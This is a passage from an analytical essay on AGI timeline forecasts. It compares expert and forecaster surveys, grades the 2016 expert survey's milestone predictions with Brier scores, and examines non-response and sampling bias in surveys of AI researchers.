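The institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking panelists to predict the panel's answers, partly because a stubborn person's own view may be less useful than their forecast of what other experts will say. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but wanted the institute to ask for each panelist's own probability as well as an answer it could score. This seems right, because the direct question would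 add only one line and most readers want to know the answer.

The 2026 question about AGI is better because it asks for a probability. But the date is still the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which could be later than the year when a system first meets the definition. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows how long a minority can keep saying that AGI has arrived while most experts disagree. Being able to score the answer is also less of an advantage for distant dates, because the institute plans to run the panel only until 2028 and would have to reassemble one to settle a forecast about 2050.

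### Forecasters who expect AGI sooner

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,800 forecasters on each question.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticizes the definition of the general system as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other parts of AI, so it could exclude a system that can do most remote office work. It also doesn't test for long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review also suggests that the site's forecasters may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

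A comparison with superforecasters seems to support that suspicion. In 2022, 33 of them, using the same definition, gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. But they answered before ChatGPT came out, while the Metaculus dates are from 2026, so some of the gap must come from four years of progress.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when he wrote a post cited in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. This is one person's forecast, not a survey, and he may have changed it since.

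The October 2026 Cybernews poll has the earliest dates. Just under half of the researchers thought AGI already existed or would exist within two years. The median answer was therefore the next option, three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. Playtech reports that only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible. Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, which 5.9% thought already existed.

Fortune (2025) reports that more than three quarters of respondents to another recent survey, from AAAI, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question was about methods, so the result is not evidence that respondents expect AGI to come late. A researcher can doubt that present methods are enough and still expect someone to find better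 ones soon. In the Cybernews poll, only 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, even though most respondents gave early dates for AGI.

### Definition, people or timing?

The table puts the main forecasts together, with the latest ESPAI dates for comparison.

| Forecasters | Answers from | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's computer scientists | 1972 | Adult human-level intelligence | About 2022 (middle answer) |
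| Baum and co-authors' AGI conference participants | 2009 | Nobel-quality research | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's conference participants | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh's AI researchers | 2017 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061 |
| Walsh's robotics experts | 2017 | Same | 2065 |
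| Walsh's website readers | 2017 | Same | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues' conference attendees | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, many systems | 2043 |
| The same attendees | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, one system | 2074 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Full automation of labor | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
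| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | 2032 |
| Cybernews researchers | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | About 2029–2031 (middle answer) |

The definition can move a forecast date by decades. Among the 2018 conference attendees, changing it from 90% of tasks with many systems to 99% with one system added about 31 years. The choice of whom to survey can matter almost as much. Walsh found a gap of 22 to 26 years between website readers and experts when both groups used the same definition.

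Experts sometimes give later dates than other groups and sometimes earlier ones, so a reader can't correct for a sample by assuming that experts, or skilled forecasters, always lean one way. In Walsh's survey, experts gave later dates than the public. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, while the experts, only about a dozen people, gave 46%. By 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

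Differences in definition don't explain why LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's, since a stricter definition would usually have a later date and LEAP's is less strict. LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and may cost five times as much as a person. HLMI must do every task, and more cheaply than a person. ESPAI's date for HLMI is 2042, while the LEAP experts' overall date is around 2057, even though they answered 16 months later, after a good deal of progress. Something other than the strictness of the definition must account for at least 15 years of difference.

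The difference could come from who was surveyed, because LEAP includes economists and policy experts, while ESPAI surveys only authors from AI venues. It could also come from the extra time and written explanations, or from the need for a majority of the panel to agree. Another possible cause is the word "occupation", which appears in LEAP's definition and in ESPAI's question about full automation, but not in ESPAI's question about HLMI. LEAP's date falls between ESPAI's two. Because the surveys differ in all these ways at once, the published results can't separate the causes.

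The gap between LEAP's and Cybernews's dates is just as hard to divide among its possible causes. Cybernews used an easier standard and surveyed a small group of publishing researchers a month after OpenAI released Astra, and each of these differences could have made its dates earlier. Measuring how much Astra alone changed opinion would require asking the same people the same question before and after the release, which LEAP could do by repeating its AGI question.

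Forecasters who agreed on a definition and on the near future would still disagree somewhat about dates. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch, a crucial difference between them is how much they infer from high benchmark scores about how far away HLMI is. Both could predict next year's scores correctly and still give dates for HLMI that are decades apart.

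## How well did the survey's forecasts for specific tasks turn out?

The 2016 survey's milestones are easier to check than forecasts about HLMI, which nobody can check until HLMI arrives or many years pass without it. Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones expected within a decade would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". That decade ended in mid-2026, and by then the 50% dates for 20 of the 32 milestones had passed.

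### What counts as feasible

The survey counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. This definition was fair to researchers, who may know what is technically possible without knowing what companies plan to build. But it makes their answers hard to grade, because the lack of a public demonstration may only mean that nobody tried.

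Respondents expected machines to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, before reaching any other milestone in the survey. They gave this a 50% chance of happening within three years, but by 2023 no machine had publicly done it. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a forum post that graded the forecasts, suggested that the task was probably achievable and that laboratories had lost interest in the game.

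The post's author, Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities, largely agreed. He gave a 40–50% chance that if the top laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have managed two of four neglected milestones: playing Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and beating the best Go players after no more practice games than a person gets. He had thought about this for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on the estimate.

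Levermore graded the forecasts by a stricter rule, counting a task as feasible by a given date only if someone had publicly achieved it within a year after that date. This is probably the best an outsider can do, but it undercounts the tasks that laboratories could have done.

### Fifteen milestones

Levermore judged that machines had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. Alexander graded the same milestones that year and counted 11. They disagreed only about the high-school essay, but their verdicts were not independent, because Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's post.

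The table covers 15 milestones. Its 50% dates come from the survey's average curves, counting from mid-2016. "Not met by 2023" means neither man thought a machine had met the condition by then.

| Milestone | Condition | 50% date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best humans | 2019 | No public success by 2023, perhaps for lack of trying | Not met by 2023 |
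| World Series of Poker | Play well enough to win it | 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat players who included a World Series champion | Met |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2022 | No public success by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| StarCraft 2 | Beat the best players at least half the time, given video of the screen | 2022 | Strong programs, but not under this condition | Not met by 2023 |
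| Factoid questions | Answer easily searchable questions better than an expert who has internet access | 2023 | Language models did it in 2022 | Met |
| Translation | Match an unskilled but fluent human for most texts and popular languages | 2024 | Graders said no in 2023, but a reader who tested ChatGPT said yes | Disputed |
| Simple Python code | Write concise, readable code for algorithms such as quicksort, given a specification and examples | 2024 | Language models did it in 2021 | Met |
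| Telephone banking | Match human operators without annoying customers more | 2024 | No public success by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Any LEGO set | Assemble it from the instructions, with non-specialized robot hardware | 2024 | No public success by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| High-school history essay | Get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 | ChatGPT came close, and GPT-4 probably did it in 2023 | Met, after a dispute |
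| Top 40 song | Produce complete audio good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | No accepted example by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| 5 km city race | Beat the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot | 2028 | No public success by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Bestseller | Write fiction good enough for the New York Times list | 2049 | No accepted example by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Putnam competition | Match the best human entrants in this university mathematics contest | 2050 | AI reached gold-medal level in a different contest in 2025 | Very probably met since |
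| Mathematics research | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Impressive results by 2026, but not shown to be routine | Unsettled |

The "not met" verdicts are three years old, and those about language could easily be out of date. A company that can build GPT-6 Astra could probably build a good telephone-banking system within a year. But to be sure the system met the condition, someone would have to compare how often it and human operators annoyed customers.

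The Putnam verdict also relies on the definition of feasibility. The Putnam is harder than a school contest, but its problems have known solutions, and by September 2026 Astra was solving nearly all of a set of research-level problems. A leading laboratory would very likely need no more than a year to match the best students.

### How the wording decides the verdict

Several milestones have short names that leave out conditions needed to judge the forecasts correctly. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar did not meet the full condition for the StarCraft 2 milestone when it reached the game's highest league in 2019, three years before the 50% date. The full condition, which AI Impacts reproduces, requires the machine to play from video of the screen, but AlphaStar received data about the game through a special interface. The machine must also beat the best players half the time, which is not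 necessary to reach the top league.

The condition for mathematics research is stricter still. The machine must come up with theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously", and the results must be publishable in top journals. The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026 would be a remarkable achievement if it is correct, but it wouldn't meet the condition, because it is a single result on a problem that people had posed long before. High scores on sets of difficult problems don't meet it either, because someone else wrote the problems. Releasing hundreds of machine-written papers at once wouldn't by itself settle the matter, since journals don't publish proofs that nobody has checked.

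The wording makes other milestones easier than they sound. Pluribus had to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker without having to enter it, and a machine's song has to be good enough for the Top 40 without having to reach it. It is fair to exclude marketing and fame, which strongly influence what sells, but this leaves no clear way to grade the result, because a song's chart position is the usual evidence that it was good enough.

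People grading a forecast can disagree even when they apply the same wording. In early 2023 Levermore ruled that machines couldn't yet write the history essay. In the discussion on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, he pointed to a high-school teacher who had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Another history teacher gave its essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example, 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass but not a high grade for a British student aged 14 to 16. After GPT-4 came out, Levermore said it probably met the condition and had probably been able to by February, but he didn't change his published verdict.

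Speech transcription is just as close a call. Levermore and Alexander both counted it as met, but a reader who tried OpenAI's Whisper on a noisy recording with an accented speaker thought a typical person would have done better. Alexander's essay is also inconsistent, since his table for the 2016 survey gives 2022 as the year machines managed transcription, while his table for the 2022 survey lists it as not yet achieved. The tables have the same inconsistency for a milestone about reconstructing a scene from video.

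### Scoring the forecasts

If the forecasts were accurate, about half of the milestones should still be unmet on their 50% dates, so a single miss isn't an error in itself. By Levermore's cutoff, eight milestones had reached the median respondent's 50% date, and machines had met four of them. That is about as close to the forecasts as a small sample can come, although some of the dates were long past, so respondents would have expected slightly more than half to be met by then.

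Counting successes this way ignores how confident people were. The Brier score takes that into account by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For someone who gave an event an 80% chance:

it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The final score is the average over all the events, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who picks at random from 10%, 50% and 90%, the probabilities in the survey's questions, would score about 0.36 on average.

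Levermore scored the median answers of the respondents who had named years. He worked out what probability those answers implied for 5.5 years after the survey, then allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work. He recorded 10% for any milestone that hadn't reached its 50% date, including the few that hadn't even reached their 10% date.

| Recorded forecast | Happened | Didn't happen | Sum of squares |
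|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives the score Levermore reports, 0.21. More than 70% of the total comes from the six milestones that machines met while the recorded forecast was still 10%, which means the respondents expected them too late. The six were reconstructing a scene from video, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, explaining a computer's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

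One changed verdict can noticeably affect the score. Levermore first published 0.19, then changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves. The score got worse entirely because of the verdict on explaining moves. The StarCraft verdict made no difference, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the sum whether or not the event happens. If the history essay counts as met, as Alexander thought, the score gets worse again, to about 0.24.

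Levermore also tested how the forecasts would have scored if the respondents had expected everything 1.5 times later or sooner. He reports scores of about 0.26 and 0.29, both worse than the actual forecasts' 0.21. Applying his rounding rule to his published medians gives 0.24 and 0.25, so the advantage of the actual forecasts may be smaller than he thought. They still score better, which is decent evidence that the respondents had no strong bias towards dates that were too early or too late.

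There is less evidence that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. By Levermore's estimate, they expected machines to meet about nine of the 32 milestones by his cutoff. A forecaster who knew only that total and gave every milestone, from poker to mathematics research, the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the respondents.

Levermore is more favorable on this point. He reassigned the forecasts to milestones at random and got a much worse score, 0.31. But he reports only one random assignment, and with his rounded probabilities the average over all possible assignments would be about 0.27. The respondents' order was therefore better than a random one, but only by enough to make up for the points they lost by being confident about the wrong tasks. They deserve more credit for predicting how many tasks would succeed than for predicting which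 ones.

### What the ten-year mark can test

Alexander concluded that the experts in the 2016 survey had got the pace of progress "just right". He counted six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast and six that arrived later, but his table lists six that were early and at least eight that were late or overdue.

The larger problem is that he counted in 2023. Many of the milestones had a 50% date of 2026, so they could already have arrived early but couldn't yet be late. One can't tell whether early and late arrivals balance until the dates have passed.

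The forecasts can be tested better in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The median ten-year probabilities that AI Impacts published add up to 12.9, so respondents who gave probabilities expected machines to be capable of about 13 of the 32 tasks by then. Interpolating between the median dates from those who gave years produces an estimate of about 18 or 19 tasks.

Machines had met 10 or 11 of the 32 tasks by 2023. Adding the Putnam competition makes 11 or 12, so one or two more would match the lower forecast. Matching the higher forecast would take six or seven more, including some of the games or robot tasks unless nearly all the remaining language and audio tasks counted as met. Carefully regrading all 32 tasks could therefore show which way of asking produced the better forecasts, which the survey team couldn't tell in 2016. The grading would have to follow the definition of feasibility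 closely, because a few neglected games could decide the result.

### One technology, many milestones

Many of the 32 milestones depended on the same invention, so they provide fewer independent tests of the forecasts than their number suggests. According to Alexander, ChatGPT met five of them when it appeared. Judging from the dates in his table, these were answering three kinds of question, explaining moves in games, and learning to sort long lists of numbers. A researcher would have been right or wrong about all five together, depending on whether they had foreseen large language models.

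A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* results have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. Nobody knows the correlation between these milestones. If it were 0.2, which is fairly modest, the 32 milestones would be worth

32 / (1 + 31 × 0.2) ≈ 4.4

independent tests. Machines met 10 milestones when the respondents expected about nine, which looks like impressive accuracy. But if ChatGPT had come out six months later, after Levermore's cutoff, the count might have been closer to five, and the same forecasts would have looked much too optimistic.

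### Why robots lagged behind writing and mathematics

Levermore thought that, compared with the forecasts, machines had progressed faster at writing text and code and slower at playing games and controlling robots. The ten-year probabilities from 2016 show how badly the respondents misjudged the order:

| Task | Median chance of being feasible by 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Not met by 2023 |
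| Fold laundry | 55% | Not met by 2023 |
| Win a 5 km city race | 30% | Not met by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 25% | Met in 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | Very probably met |
| Do publishable mathematics research | 5% | Unsettled |

The respondents thought that by 2026 a machine that could fold laundry was more than twice as likely to exist as one that could write a good essay, and 11 times as likely as one that could match the best mathematics students.

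Their expectation was understandable, since most people find folding a shirt easy and the Putnam impossible. But language models learn from text, and people had already put an enormous amount of it online, including worked mathematics. There was no comparable record of how people handle cloth. Mathematical answers are also easy to check, so a machine can practice on millions of problems without breaking anything. This explanation is easy to give in hindsight, and few respondents seem to have relied on it in 2016.

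Researchers had partly corrected the order by 2022. Between the first two rounds, the median 50% date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for mathematics research moved from 2066 to 2037. The date for laundry moved from late 2021 to 2027, and the date for the city race moved from 2026 to 2032. These are plain medians from the people who named years, so they differ from the dates on the average curves.

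### The researchers who missed what had already happened

The 2022 answers are also worse because respondents gave future dates for some milestones that machines had already met. AI Impacts had kept these milestones from the 2016 survey. Respondents put the 50% date for poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They put the dates for sorting images into new classes and for writing simple Python code in 2025, although Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

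Respondents' median forecasts for five other milestones were between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them within a few months. Alexander uses these five to answer the objection that asking about tasks AI could already do may have been unfair, because respondents could have assumed that the survey team meant something harder. The five milestones were still in the future when the survey closed, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick.

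Alexander also reports that all nine of the milestones he counted as met arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. Any milestone already met had to be early, because he was writing within about a year of the survey and every forecast was for at least two years ahead. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon, which is stronger evidence that their forecasts were too late.

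His explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty, whatever year they are asked. If machines met a milestone in 2023, someone who always answered "about seven years" would have been about right in 2016 and about six years too late in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people had given the same number of years both times, and not at all if they had kept to the same date, so their answers seem to fall about halfway between the two.

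Another possible explanation is that people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML are experts in their own part of machine learning, so a researcher who works on image recognition may never have heard of Pluribus. Either way, the 2022 answers make it harder to credit the good overall result from 2016 to the respondents' knowledge.

### Forecasts by other groups

Forecasters in other studies also tended to underestimate progress several years ahead. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks or contests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

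| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but both groups were too cautious. They were furthest off on mathematics, as the researchers had been in 2016. The same people were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain their caution.

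Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports the 2016 team's decision to combine answers, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

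People who forecast only a year ahead did better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Most had heard about it from the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress. They expected fast progress, so they differed greatly from the researchers in the 2016 survey.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
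| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although some people had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI thinks that some people failed to extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected companies to withhold high scores because such scores would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

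These forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Although they were enthusiastic about AI, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

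### From short-range tasks to HLMI

Levermore concluded that the milestone results should make readers trust the experts' unresolved forecasts slightly more. That seems reasonable for milestones due in the next few years. He was more cautious about distant events, and said he had found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades.

The later studies give little reason to think that people who make accurate short-range forecasts are more likely to be right about when HLMI will arrive. Half of the 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and they predicted the 2025 results about as well as the others. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A similar comparison from the 2022 tournament was about risks rather than HLMI, and people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation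 with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

HLMI is also hard to forecast because it includes every task. Someone could be right about 31 of 32 milestones and still be decades out on HLMI if the one they got wrong was the slowest. The 2016 respondents did best at being right on average, which helps very little in predicting a date that depends on the hardest task.

The respondents' mistakes about the order of the tasks matter more here. On the average curves, the last of the 32 milestones was mathematics research, at 43 years, and HLMI came just after it, at 45. If the respondents had thought of HLMI as the point when machines could do the most difficult intellectual work, fast progress in mathematics would be a good reason to expect it much sooner than 2061. But HLMI also includes physical tasks such as laundry, and robots were behind schedule in 2023. A forecaster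 who moves her date earlier because of progress in mathematics should also ask which task she now expects to come last, and whether she has any better grounds for dating that one.

The HLMI forecast is most comparable to the three milestones with 50% dates more than 30 years away, since they were about equally remote. Machines have very probably met one of them, the Putnam competition, about 25 years before its 50% date. This suggests that researchers can be far too cautious about distant achievements, but it is a single case from mathematics, the field in which AI has surprised forecasters most.

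## How much can a survey of researchers tell us about timing?

The milestone record is little help in judging the dates for HLMI, so a reader has to consider who supplied them. Critics of the surveys say that the respondents may not represent AI researchers, and that even a representative sample of researchers may not know when HLMI will arrive.

### The people who didn't answer

In 2016, 79% of the researchers the team contacted did not respond. Those who did gave HLMI an average chance of 50% within 45 years. If *x* is the average chance the others would have given, the average for everyone contacted is

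0.21 × 50% + 0.79 × *x*

which could be anything from 10.5% to 89.5%. The response rate by itself therefore rules out very little. The survey is informative about researchers in general only if there is some reason to think that the people who ignored it had similar views.

Grace and colleagues looked for such a reason in public records, including academic websites and Google Scholar. They compared the people who responded with a random sample of 399 who hadn't.

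| | Respondents | Non-respondents | Chance of a gap this large if the groups were really alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 1% |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | Less than 0.01% |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 2% |
| First degree from Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 28% |
| First degree from North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 31% |

They call the differences small. That is fair for region but understates the differences in the first three rows. A few famous researchers inflate the mean citation counts, but the gap remains if we average the logarithms instead, which gives about 365 citations for respondents and 600 for non-respondents.

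Their better defense is that neither citations nor seniority predicted anyone's date for HLMI. The sample may have been too small to show an effect, but we can estimate how large an effect the data allow. In their regression, one standard deviation more seniority multiplies the forecast wait for HLMI by about 1.1, and anything from 0.85 to 1.42 is reasonably compatible with the data. Judging from the test statistics, non-respondents were about 0.3 standard deviations more senior. Even at the top of the range, their dates would be only about 10% further away, or 50 years instead of 45. The same calculation for citations puts their dates at most about 8% closer. The differences between the groups therefore could not move the headline date much.

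Differences that nobody can look up are more worrying. A website may list a researcher's degrees and papers, but it rarely shows whether she thinks HLMI is ten years away or will never happen. Grace and colleagues accept that they can't rule out bias from such differences.

Grace and colleagues checked again in 2023, comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

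A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of industry researchers among respondents had little effect on the 2047 date. Suppose 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, which would put the share among respondents at about 18%, and that industry researchers expected HLMI in 12 years while everyone else expected it in 28. Restoring industry to its proper share would then move the date only about two years earlier. People from Asia, who expect HLMI sooner, were also slightly less likely to respond, but correcting for that would move the date by less than a year.

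### Grace's answers to critics

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to critics in an October 2025 Q&A for AI Impacts. One complaint was that the response rate, 15% in 2023, was low. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. This shows that the team recruited competently, but the answers may still be unrepresentative, because a survey with a normal response rate can miss most of the people who disagree.

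Other critics suspected that skeptical researchers had quit when they saw the questions. Grace points out that 95% of the people who answered any questions in 2023 finished the survey. Only 73% did in 2022, so this defense is weaker for that round. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering any questions. If all of them would have ruled out HLMI, including them would move the 50% date from 2047 to about 2054. The true effect must be much smaller, since people also close surveys for unrelated reasons, such as being interrupted.

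A third suspicion was that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and found no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. Her best evidence against the suspicion is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or severe disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%.

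That is a good answer about risk, but it doesn't necessarily apply to dates. So many people seem to have answered exactly 5% that the median stays there even if a fair number of unworried people are missing. A date from an average curve has no similar cluster of identical answers to keep it from moving. Some researchers may also decline because they dislike the subject. In 2024 the team let people explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One concern was that long-term risks get attention at the expense of other problems. People who think this probably expect HLMI later than average, but twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common they are.

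Critics have also asked whether the survey was designed to please its funders, some of whom are concerned about AI risk. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias by paying respondents and then introduce bias on purpose. Outsiders can't easily check her account of the incentives, but they can check the analysis because the team registered its 2023 plans in advance and published the anonymized answers.

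Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests offering some people much more than the usual $50 and estimating the effect. If people who responded only for the larger payment gave the same dates as everyone else, that would be better evidence against such bias than comparing citation counts.

### Who never got an invitation

Even if everyone had replied, the 2016 survey would have covered only authors at two machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these authors may not represent the whole of AI, but point out that Toby Walsh's survey of AI and robotics experts produced similar dates. Although they call his question almost identical to theirs, it was about a much easier event, so the similar dates are weak evidence that the groups agree.

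The 2023 survey provides better evidence. Grace and colleagues found that HLMI forecasts from respondents at the two original venues and the four new ones differed by only about three months. The choice of conference therefore seems to matter little within academic AI publishing.

Leaving out people who don't publish is a bigger gap, because staff at the leading companies may know things that other researchers don't. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than company researchers were. A person can expect HLMI soon and still think progress afterwards will be gradual, so this is not a disagreement about the date of HLMI. The sample was also small and unusual, with 11 current or former company researchers, nine academics and five others. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of them came through personal networks and recommendations,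 and others had published on self-improving AI.

The interviews suggest that the gap in coverage could become more important. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. If the first group is right, a survey of academics will increasingly collect the opinions of people who haven't seen the best systems.

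Adding more company researchers would fix this, but someone who takes a job at a company that is trying to build AGI presumably thinks it can be done, and may own shares that are worth more if it happens soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods from the research organization RAND, makes a similar point about the companies. The boldest claims about dates often come from the companies that invest the most, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of those claims. A good survey would invite both groups and report their answers separately.

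### Building AI and forecasting it

AI researchers may understand their field well and still be unable to predict when it will reach a milestone, just as an engineer can know how a jet engine works without knowing when airlines will fly supersonic again. Grace and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They cite Philip Tetlock's long-term study, published in 2005, which found that political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did.

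The first of their two reasons for more optimism about forecasting AI is that long-run progress in research is often regular, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable. The cost and performance of computer hardware, gene sequencing and solar power have followed fairly smooth trends, and so has AI performance in games and computer vision. Experts could use these trends in their forecasts.

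The respondents could have extrapolated from trends, but nothing in the survey shows that they did. If the trends are regular, Tetlock's result is a reason to extrapolate them directly rather than ask experts. A trend also shows only how fast something is improving. To estimate a date for HLMI, a forecaster also has to know how much more improvement is needed, and nobody has measured that.

The second reason is that an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. This works when people's errors are independent, because they partly cancel out. Suppose each respondent's date is wrong by a personal error of typically 40 years, and that everyone also shares an error of 20 years because they have read the same papers and misunderstood the same things. With *n* respondents, the typical error of the average is

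√(20² + 40²/*n*)

which is 20.2 years for 259 people and 20.0 years for 1,714. After the first few dozen people, a larger sample hardly helps. The sizes of the errors here are invented, but researchers do seem to share some. Whole groups of respondents gave much later dates when the question was about jobs, and in 2016 the typical respondent badly underestimated how soon machines would master mathematics compared with laundry.

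Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions about AI itself and found that the experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", as quoted in the RAND review. This is evidence against giving experts' predictions special weight, but it isn't very strong, because most of the predictions were informal and had vague targets. They also came largely from people who had chosen to make a prediction in public, who may be more confident than most. A survey that invites every author at a conference also reaches researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

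Relying on professional forecasters instead of researchers doesn't clearly help. Forecasters have track records, but only on questions that could be settled within a few years. Researchers know the technology but have no such records. The RAND review concludes that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each group deserves. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of exchanging arguments.

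Researchers probably know more than most people about what AI systems can do now and what might work next year, but there is very little evidence that their knowledge, or anyone else's, helps predict when something decades away will happen. This is a reason to put wider ranges around the researchers' dates, but not to replace those dates with a pundit's.

### How much thought lay behind the answers

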